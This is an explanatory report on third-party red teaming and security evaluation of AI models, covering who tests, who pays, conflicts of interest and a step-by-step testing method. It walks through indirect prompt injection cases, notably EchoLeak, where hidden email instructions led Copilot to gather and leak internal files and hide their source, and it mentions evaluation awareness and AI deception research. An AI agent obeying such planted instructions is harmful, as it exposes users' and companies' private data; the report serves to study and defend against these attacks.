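# Third-Party Red Teaming and Security Evaluation of AI Models: Practice, Evidence and Regulation

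## What is red teaming, and what makes a tester a third party?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find ways that people could misuse it or make it fail. Armies and computer-security teams practised it long before AI companies did. In AI, the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or a product built around one. Developers run their own red teams, and outside security firms, non-profits, academics and government institutes also attack the same systems. The usual argument for involving outsiders is that developers would otherwise be the only ones evaluating their own work. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability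 Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

### An example: EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data by sending an employee an email. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It can work as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes steps on its own to reach a goal. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim named EchoLeak. The attacker sends an innocent-looking message that contains hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background and follows the instructions without the employee clicking on anything. It searches internal files, pulls out sensitive material and conceals where the instructions came from.

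The *model* here is the trained network that produces Copilot's text. The *system* is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools and monitoring, including the connection to mail and files. EchoLeak was a flaw in the system, because the same model in a plain chat window would have had no mailbox to leak. A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts for abuse. Copilot had safeguards against this kind of leak. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block it at several points along the chain and failed.

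Security researchers call the technique *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving weapons advice. The attacker in a jailbreak is therefore the user, whereas in EchoLeak the user was the victim. Injection works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data in one input without clearly separating them, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some people use "AI security" for protecting AI systems from outside threats and "AI safety" for preventing harm by those systems. Outside testers do both kinds of work, often with the same tools.

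To learn much from an attack, testers first need a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, with what skill, access and resources, and for what purpose. For EchoLeak, it would describe a stranger who knows one employee's email address, has no password and wants internal documents. The stranger would also have to be patient, since Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

Testers also need a *judge*, the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. This is fairly easy to decide for a data leak, because the data either reached the attacker or did not. It is much harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon. An expert can read a few hundred such answers, but for larger numbers testers often use a second language model as the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation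 and Science, a group of government bodies, advises testers in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Five activities that go by the same name

People use "red teaming" for almost any test of an AI model. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, describes red teaming's boundaries with algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. Five activities need separating, because a reader who mistakes the output of one for that of another will draw the wrong conclusion.

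| Activity | Question it answers | What the output looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can an attacker of a given kind get past the safeguards or make the system fail? | Working attacks, with their severity, how often they succeed and suggested fixes |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | What harmful tasks could the model do if it tried its best? | Scores on tasks, often beside a human baseline or a danger threshold |
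| Automated vulnerability scanning | Does the system fall to any attack on a known list? | A log of passes and failures for each type of attack |
| Auditing | Do the company's claims, controls and practices meet stated criteria? | A report with a scope, a level of assurance and conclusions |
| Certification | Does the product or the company's way of working conform to a named standard? | A certificate that names the standard and what it covers |

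Capability testing is the easiest kind of testing to confuse with red teaming, since both can involve asking a model for help with something terrible. An evaluator measuring capability may reword prompts to reduce refusals because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains, a refusal hides what the model can do. A red team keeps the refusals because they are part of what it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that train the most capable models, wrote in August 2025 that a version of a model with limited safety training may help testers measure underlying capabilities, while adversarial testing needs representative safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prioritizes chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks in its misuse testing, and also tests whether systems can carry out sequences of actions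 on their own. The results of capability testing and red teaming have to be read together, because jailbreaking a model that can't provide useful information about pathogens adds little to the risk of a biological attack.

Scanning takes little effort and is easy to repeat, and much of what companies call red teaming could probably become scanning, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Open-source tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT already help testers automate attacks. But a list of known attacks can't cover new ones, and CAISI's experiment shows how much that can matter. CAISI tested an agent in a simulated workplace. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that newer ones have long since replaced. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate job to do and met data containing an instruction to do something else. An attack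 succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The strongest ready-made attack had an *attack success rate* of 11%. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK institute to develop attacks for this particular model, using some of the workplace tasks and holding others back for the test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker has revised in response to the particular defence. A scan that stopped at 11% would have given a badly wrong picture of how the agent performed against such an attack. An attack success rate can be the share of single attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and reports should always specify which. On a different set of five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once.

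Red teaming is closely related to penetration testing, in which security experts actively try to break into a computer system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes the two on the basis that a red team models an adversary and maps the space of vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. The paper proposes that anyone planning an exercise ask what exactly is being tested, under which threat model, for which vulnerability, and by what criteria the exercise will count as a success. A developer can write in a *system card*, the document it publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards, that experts "red-teamed" the model without answering any of these questions.

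Auditors work from criteria and may never attack anything. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who rerun a developer's tests, review the methods, or check whether the evidence supports the developer's safety conclusions. This can catch bad reasoning that no attack would expose, but it is worse than hands-on testing at finding new attacks. The Forum acknowledges this limitation for document reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party audits of leading AI companies in which auditors could set their own metrics instead of only validating the company's choices. Audit reports would follow a standard structure so that outsiders could see what each audit covered and how much assurance it provided.

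Certification adds a formal verdict, whose scope depends on the standard. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), international standards use "audit" for assessing processes and "evaluation" for assessing products, and they set separate requirements for the bodies that certify each. A certificate for a company's management system is therefore evidence that the company follows certain procedures, but only weak evidence that its chatbot will resist a determined attacker. Deborah Raji, who has audited AI systems and studied the practice, told the 2024 workshop that AI auditing and certification had little standardisation.

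### First, second and third parties

In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared system for reporting AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place testers on a spectrum of independence. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers are contractors the developer hires, and third-party testers are outsiders the developer does not control. They see outsiders as useful partly because far more people with relevant knowledge work outside any one company than inside it, and partly because outsiders have no conflict of interest.

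Aim Security was a third party by this measure when it attacked Copilot, but a tester can be free from the developer's control and still have a commercial stake. Aim sells AI security, and Goldman reports that it was offering clients interim protection for other agents that the flaw might affect.

Other papers define second and third parties differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, counts a company's contractual counterparties, such as a public agency that buys its software, and anyone they hire as second parties. *Pragmatic auditing* counts both customers and other teams in the same organisation as second parties. Under these definitions, a security firm that a developer hires for an independent check may well qualify as a third party, whereas Longpre and colleagues would call it a second party. *Outsider Oversight* notes the ambiguity and adds that,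 because the developer pays such a firm, some would not call it "external".

Developers generally use "third party" in the wide sense. At the workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company's third-party evaluations included red teaming that OpenAI solicits through its Red Teaming Network, specialist assessments by bodies such as government safety institutes, and independent research, some of which OpenAI funds. A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments by their purpose, which is to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence on them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term most broadly. Its report on third-party assessment allows one type, open-ended assessment, to involve a company's own employees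 if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the internal tests.

The term "third-party evaluator" is safest used broadly, to mean a tester that neither built the model nor belongs to the company that did. This meaning covers testers whether or not the developer pays them, so readers need to be told every time which is the case.

Supplying a tester's computers or model access can give someone control over the work, just as paying for it can. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or these suppliers. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. Its example is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, in which Kenya's AI safety institute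 built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. The paper doesn't report any AI company having control over the Kenyan team, but it is unclear whether the team could have repeated the evaluation alone.

Outsiders who work without a contract may also lack permission to test. Some developers, including Microsoft, run *bug bounties* for AI, which are standing offers to pay for reports of flaws found within set rules. These rules often exclude classes of problem such as harmful content. Researchers who go beyond them risk account bans or legal threats, so many want a *safe harbour*, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from both.

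### History, up to January 2025

Majumdar and colleagues trace the red team to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the US Defense Department to set up formal red-team units to challenge assumptions as much as to play the enemy.

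The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called "tiger teams". The idea had reached AI policy by 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described red teams that attack an organisation and optional blue teams that respond. It said that red teaming of AI technologies would be generally beneficial.

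Red teaming of language models followed in 2022, when Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models in conversation and DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out that November. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever, and it was open to the public. The meaning of the term had widened by then. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that it increasingly covered provoking a model into undesired or wrong answers, as well as testing its security.

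In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that officially defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", as quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models were to red-team them under forthcoming federal guidelines and submit the results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it does not affect developers' current duties, but its definition still appears in the literature.

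### Finding flaws and giving assurance

The order defines red teaming as a search for flaws, and red teaming is good at finding them. Longpre and colleagues define a *flaw* broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. One working attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but even a thousand failed attacks can't prove that there are none. They may suggest that the next attacker of similar skill will struggle.

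Regulators who require red teaming usually have a different aim. They want assurance that serious flaws are absent, or that something else will contain the damage when an attacker finds one. Failed attacks can support such a claim, but someone has to explain how hard the testers tried, whom they were imitating, what they could see of the model, and what would have happened after a breach. The explanation also has to account for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors in safety reasoning, and warns that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, once many different adversaries have tried.

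Copilot's record since EchoLeak suggests the warning is fair. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and had resolved the flaw by June, when Aim published its findings. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. In August 2025 the security company Varonis reported an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that stole data after a single click, and Microsoft patched it the following January. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Varonis had then used the same pattern against the business version's search function, despite its additional guardrails. On 5 December 2026 Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more zero-click methods, collectively named ReLeak. Gruss had argued in 2025 that the lasting remedy was either purpose-built controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted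 data. Until Microsoft has one of these and can show that it works, a company deciding whether to connect Copilot to its files cannot infer from the known flaws how many remain.

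## Who tests AI models from outside, and who pays them?

Four kinds of outsider do most of the testing. Security vendors sell tests to companies that build products on AI models. Crowd platforms offer prizes or bounties to large numbers of attackers. Specialists in severe risks, such as AI help with biological weapons, examine new models, usually at the developer's invitation. Academics and volunteers test whatever the public can access. Several governments also run publicly funded testing institutes, which don't need to sell anything to developers.

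### Security vendors

Most of the vendors' customers are ordinary companies, such as a bank about to release a chatbot. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) describes the platform of one vendor, Dreadnode. The platform runs more than 100 known attack methods, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, against a model or agent. It then gives the customer a list of problems to fix, ranked by severity and matched to standard security lists, such as the Top 10 for large language models from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws. Because the platform tests for known attacks, a clean result doesn't show that a model can resist new ones.

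Bigger companies have been buying these vendors. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in October 2024 and built its AI Defense product around the start-up's technology. In 2025 the security company Check Point bought Lakera for a reported $300 million (Ynetnews, *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*). F5, which sells software for delivering and securing applications, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, according to *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*, an announcement by the investor Paladin Capital Group.

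The buying continued in 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software developers use to red-team their own AI applications. In August Anaconda, which makes data science software, bought the vendor Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). CrowdStrike announced its deal for Dreadnode in November and expected to close it in the quarter ending in January 2027. It disclosed no price, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million. AI deals are still a small share of security acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. But Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as a theme that defined much of 2026.

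HiddenLayer and Mindgard are still independent companies with venture investors. HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round in September. Mindgard, which began at Lancaster University, had raised $30 million a month earlier. Both sell protection as well as tests. Mindgard's platform combines continuous red teaming with real-time threat protection, according to UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises £22m to scale AI security platform* (2026). HiddenLayer sells attack simulation alongside software that monitors running AI agents and blocks attempts to manipulate them. The new owners of Robust Intelligence and Lakera also sell both tests and protection, and Promptfoo's buyer sells AI models. None of these five firms is, or belongs to, a company that sells only tests.

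### What happens when the tester also sells the fix, or the model

A firm that sells both a test and a filter has a reason to make the first test alarming, because alarming findings help sell the filter. Once the customer has bought the filter, the firm has a reason to retest with attacks the filter already stops.

The second problem can be hard for a customer to notice, as Lakera's case shows. Check Point (2025) advertises a detection rate above 98% for Lakera's platform, with false alarms below 0.5%. The company also says the platform draws on more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf, Lakera's online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret. The announcement does not specify which attacks the 98% refers to. If they came from the Gandalf collection that shaped the filter, the figure would be weak evidence of how well the platform detects new attacks.

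Firms have decent reasons to sell the two together. Most customers want the problem fixed, and a firm that discovers a new attack can quickly add it to its own filter. The conflict is also fairly mild when the customer is the one who would suffer from a breach, since that customer wants the truth and can hire a different firm for the retest. It is more serious when the customer passes the report to someone who had no part in choosing the tester, such as a regulator or an insurer.

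OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a different conflict. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a company that uses the software to check an agent built on OpenAI's models will be relying on the developer's own test, and a company that checks an agent built on Claude will be relying on a test from Anthropic's competitor. By OpenAI's count, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools, and the research firm Sacra lists Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the model providers the software supports. OpenAI plans to build automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents. This will probably lead more businesses to test their agents, which is a benefit, but the results will be first-party evidence about OpenAI's models.

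OpenAI has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. According to Sacra, its licence is permissive and its core tests run on the user's own machine without sending prompts elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore read the code, check it for favouritism and make their own copy if they dislike the project's direction. They would find it harder to notice an attack that the maintainers had never added.

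Investors and large customers can create conflicts too. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's venture fund, M12, co-led HiddenLayer's $50 million round in 2023 and took part in its 2026 round. HiddenLayer's customers also include a frontier model provider with more than 700 million weekly users, which it did not name. Anyone reading HiddenLayer's assessment of a Microsoft product, or its comparison of two developers' models, would want to know who its investors and customers are, although none of this is evidence that it has softened a finding.

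### Crowds, specialists and academics

Crowd platforms sell access to many attackers at once. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounties for companies, and Goldman (2024) listed both as competitors of Lakera in AI security. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. The sponsor receives working attacks from people with very different backgrounds, including some it would never have thought to hire. Unlike an auditor who hopes to keep a client, a bounty hunter earns nothing by reporting that a model is fine. But if the sponsor pays the same for any successful jailbreak, most people will look for the easiest one, and a dangerous flaw that takes a month to find may get little attention.

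Few organisations specialise in severe risks, and those that do are small. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular works mainly on cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looks mostly for deception by AI models. METR measures how much AI systems can do on their own, including AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. It also estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide, including those at government institutes, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards.

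A specialist typically assesses one danger, and the findings may appear as a paragraph in the developer's system card or as a separate report. METR has sometimes done more than test a single model. Its analysis of GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, drew on OpenAI's private statements about the capabilities it expected of later models. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the company's methods and evidence. Such work reveals reasoning that nobody could learn by prompting the model, and it depends entirely on the developer agreeing to share that reasoning.

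Academics and volunteers mostly use the same access as any paying customer. They produce papers, datasets and *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions. One example is Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane that covers science questions and truthfulness in African languages. Adan and colleagues report that its team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial interfaces, partly on free credits from OpenAI, and that several co-authors had ties to a model provider. Academics can choose awkward questions that no client would pay for, but their evidence usually comes after the developer has decided to release the model.

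### Who picks the tester and who can publish

Contracts are seldom public, so the table gives the usual pattern for each kind of engagement, with plenty of exceptions.

| Engagement | Who picks the tester | Who sets the scope | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company hires a vendor to test its product | The company | The company, with advice from the vendor | Usually the company |
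| A sponsor runs a contest or bounty | Nobody: anyone eligible can enter | The sponsor | Usually the sponsor, through its rules |
| A developer invites a specialist | The developer | Both, by negotiation | Depends on the contract |
| An academic tests a public model | The academic | The academic, within the terms of use | The academic |

A bank testing its own chatbot can reasonably control everything about the test. A developer's control is harder to justify when it invites a specialist to test a model that millions of people will use, because the public is likely to treat the result as independent evidence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these engagements one by one, under confidential contracts. Regulators and the public rarely see what the parties agreed on scope, access or the right to publish. The paper's contributors include staff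 of METR and Apollo, and where published sources are lacking, it relies partly on contributors' own experience.

Developers also decide whether to have an outside test at all. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful. A developer can therefore shape the outcome without changing the report, for example by inviting a specialist in cyberattacks but nobody in biology, or by allowing four days for work that needs four weeks. Some of this control is justified. Testers may handle versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and the Forum reasonably wants them to prove that they can keep such a model secure.

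Readers of a system card often can't work out any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors. Unnamed testers can't build a public record, and readers can't ask them whether they agree with the developer's summary.

### Declining the money

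Some evaluators try to solve the problem by refusing payment. METR's policy has been to take no money from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Others take fees, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, organisations that assess frontier AI usually combine philanthropic funding with payments from the companies.

Refusing fees removes the most obvious incentive to please the client. If Anthropic disliked a METR report, METR would lose no revenue, but it could lose its invitation to test the next model, and evaluators of unreleased models can do very little without access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that would put future access at risk. Paid and unpaid evaluators both face this pressure, and confidential contracts make it hard to find out how often they have given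 in to it.

Philanthropic funders can keep paying an evaluator's staff through a dispute with a developer, whereas a firm that depends on fees from two or three developers might have to lay people off. So METR's policy probably gives it some independence, but less than the phrase "takes no money from AI companies" suggests.

### Who is able to evaluate independently?

Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in November 2026, using African evaluation projects as their main evidence. They distinguish two powers. *Design authority* is deciding what to test and how to score it. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, funding and model access needed for the test. Their rule for funding is useful well beyond Africa. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits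 from a provider as only partial control.

The team searched public documents from November 2022 to December 2025, starting with more than 200 candidate sources, and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. In four projects, outside institutions controlled the resources and all or most of the design. In five, African teams led the design but controlled no infrastructure. In the remaining three, African teams led the design and controlled at least some of the resources.

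Only two of the 12 projects reached what the study calls high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition on a foundation grant, and one set of its experiments used about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, used university hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteer annotators. Projects whose teams led the design but did not control the resources reached partial independence at most.

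The two successes were encouragingly cheap, but both concerned modest language technology, for which a team can assemble nearly everything it needs by itself. A grant would not have given either team access to an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google, and none of the 12 projects documented such access.

Poverty might explain the African results, so the team also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government testing institutes, most of them from rich countries. It coded each of the ten members' roles in each exercise, producing 29 records. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running models in any of the three. In the exercise on AI agents, the automated judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya, which worked on the Kiswahili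 material, had no control over the scoring instruments.

The study relies on published documents, so undocumented roles would appear absent. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen their share of the work. The link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. With 12 cases, the results are best read as a careful description of who controlled what. They are still evidence that writing its own questions is not enough to make an evaluator independent.

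### Should the company being checked pay?

Critics who say a company should not pay its own examiner most often cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses these figures to distinguish two ways a client can capture an auditor. Andersen was auditing arrangements that its own consultants had helped design, and it rewarded its staff for keeping the client happy.

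Andersen's consulting fees are more comparable to the fees of today's AI security vendors than its audit fees are. A firm that tests a chatbot, installs a filter and then certifies the result is checking its own work, much as Andersen was. The audit fee alone is weaker evidence, because nearly every listed company pays its own auditor and very few have a scandal like Enron's. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted consulting for audit clients but still let companies pay for their own audits. It only partly helped, and government-backed inspections have since repeatedly found auditors treating audits as a box-ticking exercise and paying too little attention to detail. Auditors' dependence on a few large clients also contributed to their failure to catch the fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

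Dependence on client fees should worry anyone designing a system for third-party AI evaluation. An accounting firm can have thousands of clients and survive losing one. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a specialist evaluator that depends on their fees would struggle if it lost any of them.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the other standard comparison. US regulators had delegated so much of their checking that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

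The people under pressure at Boeing were the company's own staff, so the case supports using outsiders and gives little reason not to pay them. It is relevant to AI because developers still do most of the safety testing of their own models. The surveys also suggest that an official duty to the public gives limited protection to employees whose managers control their careers. The same is presumably true of contractors whose clients control their next contract.

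One defense of developer-funded testing is that testers need a good reputation to win work, so they have a reason to be honest. This is more convincing for jailbreaks than for accounting, where Andersen lost its reputation only after investors had lost their money. If a firm declares a chatbot robust and strangers break it within days, everyone can see the mistake. But a false reassurance about biological weapons or hidden deception might go unnoticed for years, or until a disaster.

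Liability could help where reputation works too slowly. Investors can sue a financial auditor over a misleading opinion, but AI evaluators usually report test results under a private contract and sign no opinion for the public to rely on, which leaves injured parties with little to sue over. Under heavy liability, however, an organisation with 20 staff could not survive one large judgment, so it might stop testing the riskiest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours that protect testers without leaving a gap in liability.

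Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The paper recommends that auditors be required to reveal their financial relationships, that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and that contract terms be standardized so companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Disclosure does not remove the financial incentive, but it lets readers discount the result. At present, they often don't know who paid.

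The strongest practical defense of developers paying for outside testing is that few others are offering to. Investors put $100 million into HiddenLayer because companies will buy protection for their own systems. No ordinary customer has the same reason to buy a study of whether a new model would help someone start a pandemic, because the benefit goes to everybody. That leaves developers, governments and philanthropists to fund such studies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the field cannot reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models. Payment through insurers, regulators or an industry levy might work better, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found little empirical evidence on such schemes and recommended none of them. If specialists refused developers' money, they would probably do less testing and be only slightly more independent.

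The main objection to developers' money is that it usually comes with the power to choose the tester, end the relationship and hold back the report. Most of that objection would fall away if the developer paid a fee fixed in advance to an evaluator that someone else had chosen and that was free to publish. METR's position shows that a developer can also keep much of that power without paying anything. The question is becoming urgent, since by October 2026 California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A mandate that lets developers choose their own auditors would create many more contracts on the terms that Andersen had.

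## How does an outside team test a model, step by step?

Suppose an online retailer runs an AI customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up customers' accounts and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The retailer pays an outside security firm to attack the agent for three weeks. The retailer, the firm and the firm's findings are invented, but the steps come from published guides and real tests.

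The guides divide the work into different numbers of steps, but the order is much the same. *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Annex*, from Japan AISI, a government institute, has three processes: planning, attacking and reporting. *Red teaming for Gen AI harms*, from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has four phases. The manual that OWASP released in July 2026 has eight, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that helped write it.

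### Before the first attack

The firm and the retailer first agree what the firm can attack, when, and whom to call if something breaks. They settle on a full copy of the live system, with made-up customers and a payment ledger that moves no money. The testers can send any email and open any number of accounts, but they can't attack employees or the email provider. The law can also narrow the scope. Reflection AI, which released its first *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) in November 2026, tested for child sexual exploitation only with text it could legally use, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

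The threat model has two attackers, a stranger who knows only the support address and a real customer who wants money they aren't owed. With refunds capped at $200, neither would spend three months on a single theft, as Aim's researchers did on Copilot, but either might spend a few evenings on a trick that works repeatedly. So the testers need to know whether an attack can be repeated and whether anyone would notice. The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no clue in its final reply.

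Next they choose which harms to test for. The retailer cares about undeserved refunds, leaks of other customers' details, and promises that a court might hold it to. It is less concerned about someone getting the agent to write a rude poem. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free guide, advises testers to leave out attacks whose consequences the owner would accept, but to keep them in case circumstances change.

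The testers then settle on one version and configuration, and record the exact model, instructions, filters and permissions. They attack through the interface customers use, so that the filters get tested too. Small details of the setup can change the result. For example, Reflection ran two public injection benchmarks inside its own agent software, which cut tool outputs to 2,000 characters, and it warns that its scores aren't comparable with others' results on the same benchmarks.

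Before any attack, testers should check that the agent can do its ordinary job. In Reflection's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra had a low attack success rate partly because it completed few tasks. An agent that can't process refunds will also fail to issue the one an attacker wants. Testers should also bypass the model and send a request for a $5,000 refund directly to the payment service. If the service accepts it, the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and a successful injection could get the agent to exceed it.

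### Generating the attacks

The cheapest method is automated scanning with a fixed library of attack prompts. Because the prompts stay the same, scanning is good for comparing two versions of a system or checking that an old flaw hasn't returned. It mostly finds known flaws, because the library contains only attacks that someone has already discovered. Developers can also read these libraries and train their models to resist the attacks in them.

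An attack that works on one model may also fail on another. The organisers of the 2026 injection competition released 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. None worked on any closed model, so passing all 95 would be very little evidence that a closed model is secure.

Reflection's report is a newer example of the gap that CAISI found between fixed and adaptive attacks. For its own injection tests, Reflection planted the same message impersonating the user in every scenario. On one benchmark, its model, Beam, carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of 949 episodes. After Reflection added a short defensive policy to the agent's instructions, the rate was 0.3%. Reflection states that these figures measure resistance to one fixed attack. It also commissioned Gray Swan, the contest organiser, to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker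 that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely succeeded, but Reflection reports that a persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios. The scenarios and agent software differed between the two tests, so Shade's ability to adapt does not account for the whole gap.

Human experts are slow and expensive, but they can understand what a business does. At the retailer, a tester notices that the refund policy waives returns for broken glassware, and that the agent cannot check whether a glass is broken. The tester can then try to claim a refund for an intact glass, an attack that no library would contain. But the results depend heavily on the individual tester, and a team can easily run out of time. Reflection used 1,000 hours of red teaming with the company Handshake and 500 with another, Mercor, to cover 13 categories of harm. That is about 115 hours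 per category if the time was split evenly.

A crowd of testers tries a wide variety of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran that year with the UK's AISI, which drew 1.8 million attempts, far more than any hired team could make by hand. But the sponsor has to open a realistic version of its system to strangers, and our retailer isn't willing to do that for an agent with access to its refund rules and fraud checks.

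An attacker model automates some of an expert's work by proposing an attack, reading the target's answer and revising the attack. It is well suited to long conversations and large numbers of scenarios, which human testers can find tedious, but it will probably favour the strategies it learned in training. Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution when comparing results across models.

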